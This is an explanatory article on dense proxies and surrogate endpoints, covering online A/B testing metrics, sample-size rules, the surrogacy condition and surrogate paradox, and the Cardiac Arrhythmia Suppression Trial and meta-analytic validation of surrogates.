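# Dense Proxies for Sparse Outcomes: Fast Signals That Stand In for Slow or Expensive Evaluations

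## What a dense proxy is and why slow outcomes need one

A dense proxy is a measurement that arrives quickly and for almost every case, used in place of a result that is slow, rare or expensive to obtain. Suppose a social media company has a new algorithm for ranking posts and wants to know whether more people will use the service every day in six months if it adopts it. The company shows the new ranking to some users for a week or two, then uses their clicks, comments and return visits to decide. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of case as the standard problem of online testing. The paper came out of a workshop where 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities agreed that the outcomes platforms care about take too long to measure in an ordinary test. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs 10,000 to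 100,000 tests a year, sometimes more, and in a 2019 account from 13 organisations, most tests ran for two weeks or less.

The target outcome is the result we care about, here daily use after six months. It is slow, rare or expensive to observe. Proxies are quantities we measure in its place because they are faster, cheaper or more frequent, such as clicks and return visits in the first week. A signal is dense if it gives an informative value for nearly every unit (a person, a journey, a training run) or nearly every step of a process, and sparse if it gives few informative values. The same outcome can be sparse early and dense later, as the six-month result has no value for any user on day 14 but has one for every user in the test by month seven.

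### Experiments, effects and correlation

The company's test is a randomised experiment, which the industry calls an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to the new ranking or the old one, so the two groups are alike on average in age, habits, enthusiasm and everything else except the ranking. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the ranking.

The treatment effect for one person is the difference between that person's outcome with the treatment and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so experimenters estimate the average effect instead. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, writes this average as τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over everyone. With random assignment, experimenters can estimate τ by subtracting the untreated group's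 mean outcome from the treated group's.

That establishes the effect on first-week clicks, but not on use after six months. People often infer the second from a correlation, the degree to which two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1 with 0 for no linear relation. Users who click a lot in the first week tend to still be around six months later, but part of this may be due to a confounder, a third factor that drives both. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of free time. People with free evenings click more and stay longer. A new ranking can get busy people to click more without giving them more free time, so they may not stay longer.

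A proxy can correlate with an outcome in two distinct ways. Unit-level correlation is how closely the proxy and outcome move together across individual people, runs or cases. Effect-level correlation is how closely an intervention's effect on the proxy tracks its effect on the outcome, across many interventions. A company deciding on a new ranking needs high effect-level correlation, but its records of user behaviour mostly show unit-level correlation.

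### Delay, rarity and cost

Outcomes are sparse for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that Meta uses to check its proxies, lists three: the outcome matures too slowly, happens too rarely, or is too hard to measure directly.

Delay is the mildest case because the process has already begun and its early stages are visible. Chen describes a retailer that tests an email campaign on customers who enter the test over four weeks. The target outcome is a purchase within two weeks of the email, but website visits and items in the basket show up within a day or two. At a review 2.8 weeks in, only two sevenths of the customers enrolled so far have had their full two weeks. The retailer can wait until week six, when every customer will have had that time, or use the visits and baskets to judge the campaign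 sooner.

Waiting helps much less when outcomes are rare. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. The same calculation gives roughly 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

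By its own figures, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since covered about 220 million miles without a human driver, up to March 2026, with 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars use only pre-mapped city roads. The total is still short of RAND's 275 million, and serious crashes are too rare to judge safety in a single city. In Atlanta, after 5.4 million miles, Waymo found statistically significant reductions (too large to put down to chance) in injury crashes and in crashes that set off an airbag. But a typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have no such crash about 30% of the time, so a clean record there would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

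Other outcomes can be measured today, but measuring them is expensive. Chen's examples are surveys, human labelling and purchases that a company must match from offline records. At Meta, reviewers have to read content to determine whether it breaks the rules. In such cases, one can look for a cheaper version of the measurement, or pay for a few full measurements and predict the rest.

### What a denser signal saves

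A rule of thumb from medical statistics puts a number on the gain. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, suggested that statisticians memorise

n = 16s²/d²

where n is the number of people in each of two groups, s² the variance of the outcome (its spread from person to person) and d the difference one hopes to detect. For an event that either happens or does not, with frequency p, the variance is p(1−p), so n = 16p(1−p)/d².

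The 16 comes from two conventions. The difference between two group means has a standard error, its typical chance variation, of √(2s²/n). Experimenters usually declare a result when the observed difference exceeds about two standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, which requires d to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Setting d equal to 2.84 standard errors and solving for n gives a coefficient of about 16. For 90% power, Lehr gives a coefficient of 21.

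Suppose an intervention cuts an event of frequency 1 in 1,000 by 20%, from 0.0010 to 0.0008. The rule gives 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002², or about 400,000 people per group. Suppose it also cuts a precursor of frequency 1 in 10 by 20%, from 0.10 to 0.08. The rule then gives 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02², or 3,600 people per group, which is smaller by a factor of about 110. (Lehr sets p at the average of the two groups, which yields about 360,000 and 3,300 and leaves the ratio almost unchanged.) With a relative fall r, the rule becomes n = 16(1−p)/(r²p), so for any rare event the comparison group must be large enough to produce about 16/r² events, or 400 in this case.

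A common outcome can also give too little information if interventions barely change it. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes this situation at Netflix. A subscription service can see who has stayed at the end of a test, but most changes to its recommendations affect retention too little to detect without a very large test. For example, if retention is 90% and the effect is a tenth of a percentage point, Lehr's rule gives a required sample size of 1.44 million people per group.

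Proxies have also produced large measured gains. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) built a proxy for long-term daily active users from over 300 tests on a large recommendation system, then tried it on more than 500 later tests. The proxy reached statistical significance 8.5 times as often as the short-term count of daily users. In tests where the long-term count had really changed, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the short-term count.

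The comparison between 400,000 and 3,600, however, assumes that the intervention changes the rates of both events by the same proportion. If it cuts the rare event by 20% but the precursor by only 2%, the test on the precursor needs 360,000 people per group, and its advantage nearly disappears. If it cuts the precursor by 20% but leaves the rare event unchanged, 3,600 people per group will usually be enough to reach a confident wrong conclusion. In medicine, a proxy for how patients feel, function or survive is called a surrogate endpoint. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) points out that a treatment can improve such a proxy while harming the patient. The formal requirement, called the surrogacy condition, is that once the proxy and a person's baseline traits are known, the treatment gives no further information about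 the outcome.

Most proxies fall somewhere in between, and for these Chou works out how the required sample grows as the alignment gets worse. Past a certain point no sample is large enough. For a decision that rests on the proxy alone, Chou's condition reduces to a short formula. Let ρ be the effect-level correlation, and let k be the intervention's true effect on the goal, in standard deviations of such effects across interventions. Then 80% power is attainable only if k is greater than 0.84√(1−ρ²)/ρ. At a correlation of 0.8 that means k above 0.63; at 0.5 it means k above 1.46, which rules out most interventions. The reason is simple enough. Below the threshold, more than a fifth of the interventions with that benefit leave the proxy flat or push it down, and more users only measure the misleading movement more exactly. (The model assumes that effects follow a bell curve around zero.)

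More sensitive metrics also tend to be less aligned with the long-term goal. Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics and found that those that reached significance more often had weaker correlations with that goal. They advise trying a larger or longer experiment, or one that includes only the users the change affects, before building any proxy.

### Ways of building one

People have come up with proxies in many fields, mostly independently, but the constructions are few.

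| Construction | Example of a proxy | Target outcome | Problem it eases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage of the same process | Item in the basket within two days | Purchase within two weeks | Delay |
| Frequent precursor | Near-misses and minor crashes | Fatal crashes | Rarity |
| Continuous score behind a pass-or-fail result | Probability that a language model gives to the right answer | Whether it answers correctly | Rarity of passes |
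| Cheaper run | Small model trained on part of the data | Performance of the full-size model | Cost |
| Intermediate rewards | Points for each subgoal on the way | Winning the game | Delay and rarity within one attempt |
| Learned prediction | Forecast of retention from first-week behaviour | Retention after six months | Delay or cost |

The continuous score is perhaps the least obvious of these. If two models both fail all 50 problems in a test, their pass counts are identical, but the probabilities they gave to the right answers can still distinguish them, with every problem contributing a value.

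Learned prediction is the most flexible way to build a proxy and the easiest to trust too much. Darmon and colleagues warn that predictions can look accurate for individuals and still give a biased total, for instance when the people with known outcomes differ from the rest, or when the errors differ between treated and untreated groups. In two of six uses at Meta that they describe in detail, the checks ruled out every candidate proxy. A prediction can also stand in for another proxy. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) considers experiments in which a language model's output replaces the clicks of human users. Using such a test to estimate long-term results relies on the model's clicks standing in for human clicks and on human clicks standing in for the long-term outcome, and a failure at either step can make the conclusion wrong.

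### Estimating, choosing and optimising

How good a proxy has to be depends on its use. Its uses fall into a rough order by how much selection they involve.

Someone who estimates an effect wants to know how much one intervention changes the target outcome, so both the estimate and its stated uncertainty have to be right. But nobody picked the intervention for its proxy score, so a relation between proxy and outcome that held for similar interventions in the past has a fair chance of holding again.

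Choosing among a few options is less demanding in one respect, because the proxy only has to rank them correctly. The specialists in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop mostly judged proxies by whether they led to the same decision as the long-term result, which Sigerson and colleagues note may be a lower bar than an accurate estimate. They cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But *Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) shows a test of three versions of a retrieval system at Meta in which the best version on day 1 was no longer the best a week later. Selecting options by proxy also weakens the correlation between proxy and outcome among the options selected, because an option may have scored well partly through luck or through something the proxy measures that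 isn't part of the goal.

Optimising a proxy hard means searching through many options, or training a system directly, for a high proxy score. The search tends to find options unlike any in the data used to establish the relation between proxy and outcome, and the relation must hold for those options too. One workshop participant gave the example of a company whose past tests show that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. A team then raises day-7 engagement by sending users a notification every seven days, and the day-7 figure no longer predicts day-60 engagement. Feng and colleagues handle drift between short-term and long-term effects by measuring the target outcome throughout the search. Their system runs one long test alongside a series of short ones and uses the long-term results to correct the predictions from the short tests. At Meta, this cut the time for a round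 of tuning by more than 60%.

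## When an effect on the proxy implies an effect on the outcome

Among a company's users, first-week clicks can correlate almost perfectly with use after six months, even when the effects of new rankings on clicks are unrelated to their effects on later use.

### Two correlations that can disagree

*Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a small model of how this happens, which extends easily to several tests. Suppose half of a company's users have free evenings, which add 10 points each to a user's click score and later-use score. Each score also varies by chance, independently of the other, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The company tests four new rankings, each on a random half of its users.

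| Ranking | Effect on click score | Effect on later use | Correlation across users in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0.96 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0.94 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0.94 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0.96 |

The unit-level correlation is about 0.95 in every test. Free evenings contribute 25 to the covariance of the two scores, the ranking adds or subtracts only 0.25, and each score has a variance of 26.25. Users differ far more than any ranking changes them, so this correlation mostly reflects who has free evenings. The effect-level correlation is exactly zero. Of the two rankings that raise clicks, one raises later use and the other lowers it by the same amount.

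Medical trials show the same gap in real data. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, analysed a trial comparing the drug interferon-α with a placebo in age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys vision. Their proxy for the number of letters a patient could read on an eye chart at one year was the number at six months. After adjustment for treatment, the two scores had a correlation of 0.75 across patients, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.82. The trial gave a pair of scores for every patient but only one pair of treatment effects. The ratio of the drug's effect at one year to its effect at six months was 1.45, with a confidence interval from −0.48 to 3.39, so even its sign was uncertain.

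### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. A test for any effect of the treatment on the proxy must also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. To secure this he introduced what is now the surrogacy condition. With T for the treatment, S for the proxy, Y for the outcome and X for baseline traits, it reads

Y ⊥ T | S, X

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Among people with the same baseline traits and the same proxy value, the treated and the untreated must have the same distribution of outcomes. To estimate an average effect, it is enough that they have the same average outcome, E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]. Prentice's full criteria add three simpler requirements: the treatment affects the proxy, the treatment affects the outcome, and the proxy predicts the outcome.

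The condition works because it leaves the treatment only one way to change the outcome. Setting baseline traits aside, the average outcome in a group is

E[Y | T] = Σ P(S = s | T) × E[Y | S = s, T]

which adds up, over all proxy values, the share of people at that value times their average outcome. Under the surrogacy condition the average outcome at each value is the same with and without treatment, so the treatment can act only by moving people between values. For a marker that a person either has or lacks, the sum reduces to

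effect on Y = (E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y | S = 0]) × effect on S

If people with the marker survive 20 percentage points more often, a treatment that gives it to an extra 10% of people raises survival by 2 points. Under the condition, a treated patient with a blood pressure of 130 has the same outlook as an otherwise similar untreated patient with the same blood pressure.

When a proxy has more than two values, a treatment can change the proxy without changing the outcome, or move their averages in opposite directions, even if the condition holds perfectly. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with three proxy levels, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients reach the outcome, whatever their treatment. The treatment moves 200 of 500 patients out of the middle level, half up and half down. This changes the proxy's distribution a great deal, but the overall outcome rate stays at 56%. Now suppose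 the outcome is recovery and the three rates are 20%, 80% and 90%. The same shift cuts recovery from 77% to 67%, while the average proxy level stays the same. If a few more patients moved up, the average proxy level would rise and recovery would still fall. Converting each patient's proxy value into an expected outcome before averaging avoids these problems.

### A route around the proxy

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment worsens the outcome even though it improves a proxy that is positively related to the outcome. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) identifies three possible causes: the treatment also affects the outcome by another route, a hidden factor affects both the proxy and the outcome, or the treatment improves the proxy in people whose outcome does not benefit from that improvement. Usually, these causes only make the predicted effect too large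 or too small.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives class size as an example of another route. Smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings partly through skills, such as persistence, that test scores do not fully capture. Suppose the gain in scores predicts 1% higher earnings and the gain in persistence adds another 2%. An analyst who looks only at scores will predict a third of the true effect. Effects that bypass scores can also be negative. If schools fund the smaller classes by cutting something worth 4% of later earnings, scores still rise but earnings fall by 1% overall.

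A second proxy can sometimes capture an effect on the outcome that bypasses the first. If part of the effect runs through persistence, for example, the analyst can measure persistence too. Athey and colleagues expect researchers to need several proxies for this reason.

### A hidden cause of both

It is tempting to think that a proxy must satisfy the surrogacy condition if the whole effect of the treatment passes through it. Chen gives a two-line counterexample. Let T be 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, and let U be a hidden trait, such as general health, that random assignment has balanced between the groups. Then set

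S = T + U
Y = S + U

Nothing bypasses the proxy. The treatment raises S by 1, and that raises Y by 1. Now compare two people who both have S = 3. The untreated one must have U = 3, so Y = 6. The treated one got a point of S from the treatment and has only U = 2, so Y = 5. In general U = S − T, and substituting this into the second equation gives

E[Y | S, T] = 2S − T

Among people with the same proxy value S, the treated do worse than the untreated by 1, even though the treatment helps everyone. This happens because random assignment made the two groups equally healthy overall, but not at each value of S.

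Among untreated people, S equals U and Y equals 2S, so in past records each extra point of the proxy goes with two extra points of the outcome. An analyst who applies that slope to the treatment's effect on S will predict a gain of 2 in Y when the real gain is 1. With a stronger hidden cause, even the sign of the prediction can be wrong. If Y = −S + 3U, the slope among untreated people is still 2, but the treatment lowers Y by 1.

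### Gains and losses in different people

The remaining cause of the paradox is perhaps the hardest to see, because every average looks favourable. Suppose 100 people receive a treatment that affects survival only through a marker. The treatment gives the marker to 30 people who would otherwise lack it, removes it from 20 who would otherwise have it, and leaves the other 50 unaffected. Having the marker raises the probability of survival by 0.1 for each of the 30 and by 0.5 for each of the 20.

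| Group | Change in number with the marker | Value of the marker to each | Change in expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who gain it | +30 | 0.1 | +3 |
| 20 who lose it | −20 | 0.5 | −10 |
| 50 unaffected | 0 | any | 0 |
| All 100 | +10 | | −7 |

The marker rises by 0.10 on average. Even if the marker has no effect on survival in the unaffected 50 people, its average effect across all 100 is a gain of 0.13. Multiplying the two averages gives a predicted gain in survival of 0.013, but survival actually falls by 0.07.

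The product is wrong because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. If D is the change in a person's marker and V is what the marker is worth to that person, then

E[D × V] = E[D] × E[V] + Cov(D, V)

The covariance here is −0.083 because the people who lose the marker are those whose survival depends on it most. A researcher who knew each person's group in advance could do the calculation separately for each group and get the right answer. When group membership is unknown, it acts as a hidden cause of both the marker and survival.

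Chen, Geng and Jia, who named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007), illustrated it with an invented drug for irregular heartbeat. In 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a normal rhythm from 2% to 99%, but raises the chance of survival only from 98% to 99%. In the other 30%, it lowers the chance of a normal rhythm from 98% to 79%, and 98% of these patients survive if their rhythm is normal, while none survive if it isn't. Averaged over all patients, the drug raises the rate of normal rhythm by 62.2 percentage points and a normal rhythm raises survival by 30.1 points, yet the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points.

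A milder mismatch can matter even if the treatment helps everyone. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the people whose proxy improves most are those whose outcome improves least. Suppose the proxy gain rises from 2 to 3 across the population while the outcome gain falls from 2 to 1. Treating everyone is the right decision by either measure. But if there is money to treat only half, choosing the people with the largest proxy gains yields an average outcome gain of 1.25, compared with 1.5 for a random half and 1.75 for the half with the largest outcome gains.

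### Rival accounts of a good surrogate

The first complaint about Prentice's condition was practical. To confirm it, researchers have to show that the treatment has no effect on the outcome after adjusting for the proxy, and a small trial will often find no significant effect whether or not there is one. In the interferon trial, Buyse and Molenberghs also looked at a yes-or-no version of the proxy, defined as losing at least two lines of vision at six months. The outcome was a loss of at least three lines at one year. Interferon was harmful, with an odds ratio for the outcome of 1.93. After adjustment for the proxy, the ratio was 1.44 and no longer significant (p = 0.34). The proxy formally passed, but the trial had only 190 patients, so passing was weak evidence that the condition held. The reply is that the condition still works as a filter, because an effect that stays significant after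 adjustment does count against a proxy.

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested in 1992 that researchers estimate how much of the effect the proxy explains, instead of testing whether it explains all of it. If β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β_S the effect after adjustment for the proxy, the proportion explained is

PE = 1 − β_S / β

A proxy that satisfies the surrogacy condition has a PE of 100%. In the interferon trial, β was 0.66 and β_S was 0.36 (both log odds ratios), so the PE was 45%, with a confidence interval from −30% to 435%. With ten times as many patients and the same estimates, the interval would have been 22% to 75%. Estimating the PE precisely requires a precise estimate of β, and researchers who have one no longer need a proxy for this treatment.

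The name is also misleading, because PE can exceed 100%. If S = T + U and Y = S + U, then β is 1 and β_S is −1, so PE is 200% for a proxy that carries the whole effect. Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing PE with two numbers: the ratio of the effect on the outcome to the effect on the proxy, and the association between proxy and outcome after adjustment for treatment. This separates the effect level from the unit level, which PE mixes. The ratio is still hard to estimate from one trial, so the usual solution is to pool many trials.

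Frangakis and Rubin (2002) made the more basic objection that treated and untreated people with the same proxy value, whom Prentice compares, may be different kinds of people, as they are when U is hidden. They proposed grouping people by both S(0), the proxy value a person would have without treatment, and S(1), the value with it. The review *Informed decision-making* describes these groups, called principal strata, as sets of people alike in both potential values. Comparing outcomes with and without treatment within a stratum gives a causal effect. A principal surrogate must then satisfy causal necessity, which means that where the treatment leaves the proxy unchanged, it also leaves the outcome unchanged.

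Nobody can observe both S(0) and S(1) for the same person, so researchers have to infer each person's stratum. This is easier in some vaccine trials, where S(0) may be known for everyone because an unvaccinated person who has never been exposed to a virus has no antibodies to it. Causal necessity does not exclude the paradox either. In the example with 100 people, the 50 whose marker stays the same have no change in survival, so the marker satisfies causal necessity, but survival in the whole group still falls. A defender can answer that anyone who could identify the strata would see the problem at once, because the 20 people who lose the marker and the 30 who gain it are in different strata.

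Chen, Geng and Jia showed that the paradox can occur under Prentice's criterion, the principal criterion and the "strong surrogate" criterion, which requires the whole effect to pass through the proxy. This is consistent with the product formula for a yes-or-no marker under Prentice's condition, because their paradox concerns the causal effect of having the marker. When there is a hidden cause, that effect can be positive even though people with the marker do worse on average.

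Their alternative is the consistent surrogate, a proxy whose direction of change reliably gives the direction of the effect on the outcome. This is a lower standard than predicting the size of the effect, but it is enough for many decisions. However, the conditions they give for it involve the hidden cause itself. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) objects that no data can therefore confirm those conditions.

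VanderWeele's work on consistent surrogates faces much the same objection, since two of his three causes involve hidden traits or pairs of outcomes that nobody observes together. Its advantage is that researchers can sometimes rely on knowledge of the mechanism instead. If the treatment works only through the marker and takes the marker away from nobody, and the marker harms nobody, then the treatment harms nobody and the average outcome cannot fall. A biologist may have good grounds for all three claims without knowing who belongs to which group.

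Yin and colleagues offer a criterion that uses only quantities researchers can estimate. It applies, in its simplest form, to a yes-or-no marker that carries the whole effect. Let γ be the average causal effect of having the marker on survival. At worst, treated people survive at the rate they would have if everyone had the marker, minus the share of them who lack it. At best, untreated people survive at the rate they would have if nobody had it, plus the share of them who have it and survive. The gap between the two hypothetical rates is γ, so the treatment must raise survival if

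γ > P(S = 0 | T = 1) + P(Y = 1, S = 1 | T = 0)

So γ has to exceed at least one of two thresholds, not just zero. In the heart drug example, 7.0% of treated patients lack a normal rhythm, and 30.2% of untreated patients have one and survive. These add up to a threshold of 0.372. γ is only 0.301, and the drug correctly fails the criterion. If γ exceeds neither threshold, some pattern of hidden causes would produce the same data together with the paradox.

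### What data can test

| Condition | Data that can test it |
|---|---|
| Proxy and outcome move together across people | Both measurements for the same people |
| Surrogacy condition | Treatment, proxy and outcome for the same people |
| Marker's causal effect clears Yin and colleagues' threshold | Proxy and outcome under the control treatment, proxy alone in the new trial, and separate causal evidence on the marker |
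| Effects on proxy and outcome move together across interventions | Many finished experiments that measured both |
| Causal necessity within principal strata | None without further assumptions, since S(0) and S(1) are never both visible |

Companies and governments often have an experiment that recorded only treatment and proxy, and separate records that contain only proxy and outcome. Athey and colleagues point out that the surrogacy condition then has no testable implications. If all three are measured on the same people, the condition can be tested, but a rejection doesn't show whether the treatment also affected the outcome without going through the proxy or a hidden cause affected both proxy and outcome. In the case of S = T + U, the test would reject a proxy that carries the entire effect.

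A proxy can pass such a test and still give misleading estimates. Chen used data from an email-marketing experiment on 64,000 customers, with website visits standing in for purchases, and compared an estimate that assumes the surrogacy condition with one that does not. A large disagreement between the two indicates a violation. The estimate that assumed the condition was off by 24.9%, and its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time, yet the test detected the violation in just 11% of random splits of the data. It did detect the same kind of violation in an advertising experiment with about 14 million users. But larger samples also narrow the confidence intervals, so smaller violations can put the true effect outside them. In Chen's simulations, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 people shifted the range of harmful but usually undetected violations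 but did not eliminate it.

Researchers who care only about the direction of the effect can test less strict conditions. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that together exclude the paradox. First, higher proxy values must go with better outcomes in both the treated and untreated groups. Second, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the proxy upwards, so that at least as many treated as untreated people lie above every threshold. Third, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same proxy value. Unlike Prentice's condition, the third condition allows the treatment to have benefits that bypass the proxy.

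*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) notes two limits on these checks. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy can fail them and still be safe. For example, if S = T + U and Y = S + U, the treated do worse at every proxy value, but the treatment still helps. Researchers also have to run the checks on an earlier study, because the new one has no outcomes yet. Applying the result to the new study assumes comparability, meaning that the proxy and the outcome are related in the same way in both studies.

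Some statisticians instead estimate the probability of the paradox in a new study from the spread of results in earlier studies. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) warns that existing methods of this kind rely on strong assumptions, including that relations are linear and that proxies and outcomes jointly follow a bell curve in both treatment groups.

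## Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced frequent extra beats. They widely prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. A large randomised trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Statisticians now check a surrogate endpoint across many trials to see whether treatments that improve it also improve the clinical outcome.

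### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The extra beats start too early, in the heart's lower chambers, and often cause no symptoms. They looked like a good target for drugs because earlier studies had found that frequent extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). The beats were also a dense signal. A patient with six an hour has about 144 a day, so a portable heart monitor can soon show whether a drug suppresses them, whereas deaths take months or years to accumulate.

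The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening arrhythmias and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney writes that they had also become very popular for suppressing harmless-looking extra beats. Their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. But nobody had shown in a trial that suppressing the beats saved lives. A pilot study of about 500 patients had tested only whether a larger trial was feasible.

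That larger trial, CAST, began in June 1987. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of its registry entry, lists 27 centres and a target of 4,400 patients. Patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and had mild symptoms or none. They first took the drugs openly so that doctors could find one that suppressed the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by March 1989, and a drug had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727, who had all responded to treatment as judged by the proxy, were randomised. Of these, 1,455 received encainide, flecainide or a placebo, and 272 received moricizine or a placebo.

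In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died during an average follow-up of 10 months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. The full analysis, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the final death count.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
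| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

This amounts to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators continued testing moricizine in a second trial, summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). They stopped that trial early too, because more patients died on the drug than on placebo in the first 14 days of treatment. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest from arrhythmia, compared with 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

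Suppressing the extra beats may have brought no benefit because the beats and the deaths had a common cause. A damaged heart can produce extra beats and also be prone to fatal arrhythmias, and suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage. Maloney notes that beta blockers, another type of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing the beats.

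If a hidden cause had been the only problem, the drugs would not have changed the death rate. The extra deaths suggest that the drugs also did harm through an effect that bypassed the proxy. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that passes through heart muscle. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain that in muscle short of blood, this slowing can let the signal circle back and re-excite tissue it has already passed, which can start a dangerous arrhythmia. That would fit the 43 arrhythmia deaths, but it fits less well with the excess of other heart deaths, most of which the investigators attributed to shock after another heart attack. In 1991 they still regarded the mechanism as unknown.

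The hypothetical heart drug in the previous section caused harm by worsening the heart rhythm of a minority of patients. That explanation is less convincing for CAST, because the trial's open phase had screened out patients whose abnormal beats the drugs failed to suppress.

Karakasis and colleagues also argue that doctors have applied the result too broadly. About 78% of the patients joined the trial within 30 days of their heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Observational studies of flecainide in people with stable heart disease look more reassuring. But doctors chose who received the drug in those studies, and Karakasis and colleagues do not think they justify a change in practice.

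### Comparing effects across trials

Because a single trial gives only one pair of effects, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out a method for pooling many trials. The first stage estimates two numbers for each trial i: the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α_i, and its effect on the clinical outcome, β_i. The second stage fits a line through these pairs, with one point per trial:

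β_i = a + b × α_i + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line accounts for,

R² = Cov(α, β)² / (Var(α) × Var(β))

which is the square of the effect-level correlation. (A fuller version of the model also uses the average level of the surrogate in each trial's control group.) When a new trial has measured only the surrogate, researchers put its α into the equation and read off a predicted β.

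An R² can make a surrogate seem more informative about the size of the effect than it is. Once α is known, the remaining spread in β is √(1 − R²) times the original spread. An R² of 0.94 leaves 24% of the spread, an R² of 0.69 leaves 56%, and an R² of 0.5 leaves 71%.

Buyse and colleagues tried the method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients in total. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival. Four trials give too few data points for a regression, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate small trial, which gave them 50 points. The trial-level R² was 0.94, and the individual-level R², after adjustment for treatment and trial, was 0.89. They concluded that time to progression could replace survival in this disease.

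Buyse and colleagues also reanalysed the interferon trial in macular degeneration, where the earlier analysis of sight at six months had been inconclusive. Splitting the trial into its 36 centres gave a trial-level R² of 0.69 and a patient-level R² of 0.48. They judged both values too low for sight at six months to stand in for sight at one year.

Unlike Prentice's criteria, the method does not require the treatment to have a significant effect on either measure. It does require many trials, and dividing a few trials by treatment centre is a weak substitute. Some of the centres in these examples had only two patients. Estimates from so few patients vary a lot by chance, and the estimated effects on the two measures share some of that variation because they come from the same patients.

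### Blood pressure and the surrogate threshold effect

*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure of how much a drug must improve the surrogate before patients can expect to benefit, which R² doesn't show. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts an effect on the outcome greater than zero. Researchers find it by drawing the regression line with a 95% prediction band, which shows where the result of a new trial is likely to fall. The threshold is the point where the lower edge of the band rises above zero. A weak relation widens the band and raises the threshold, and sometimes there is no threshold.

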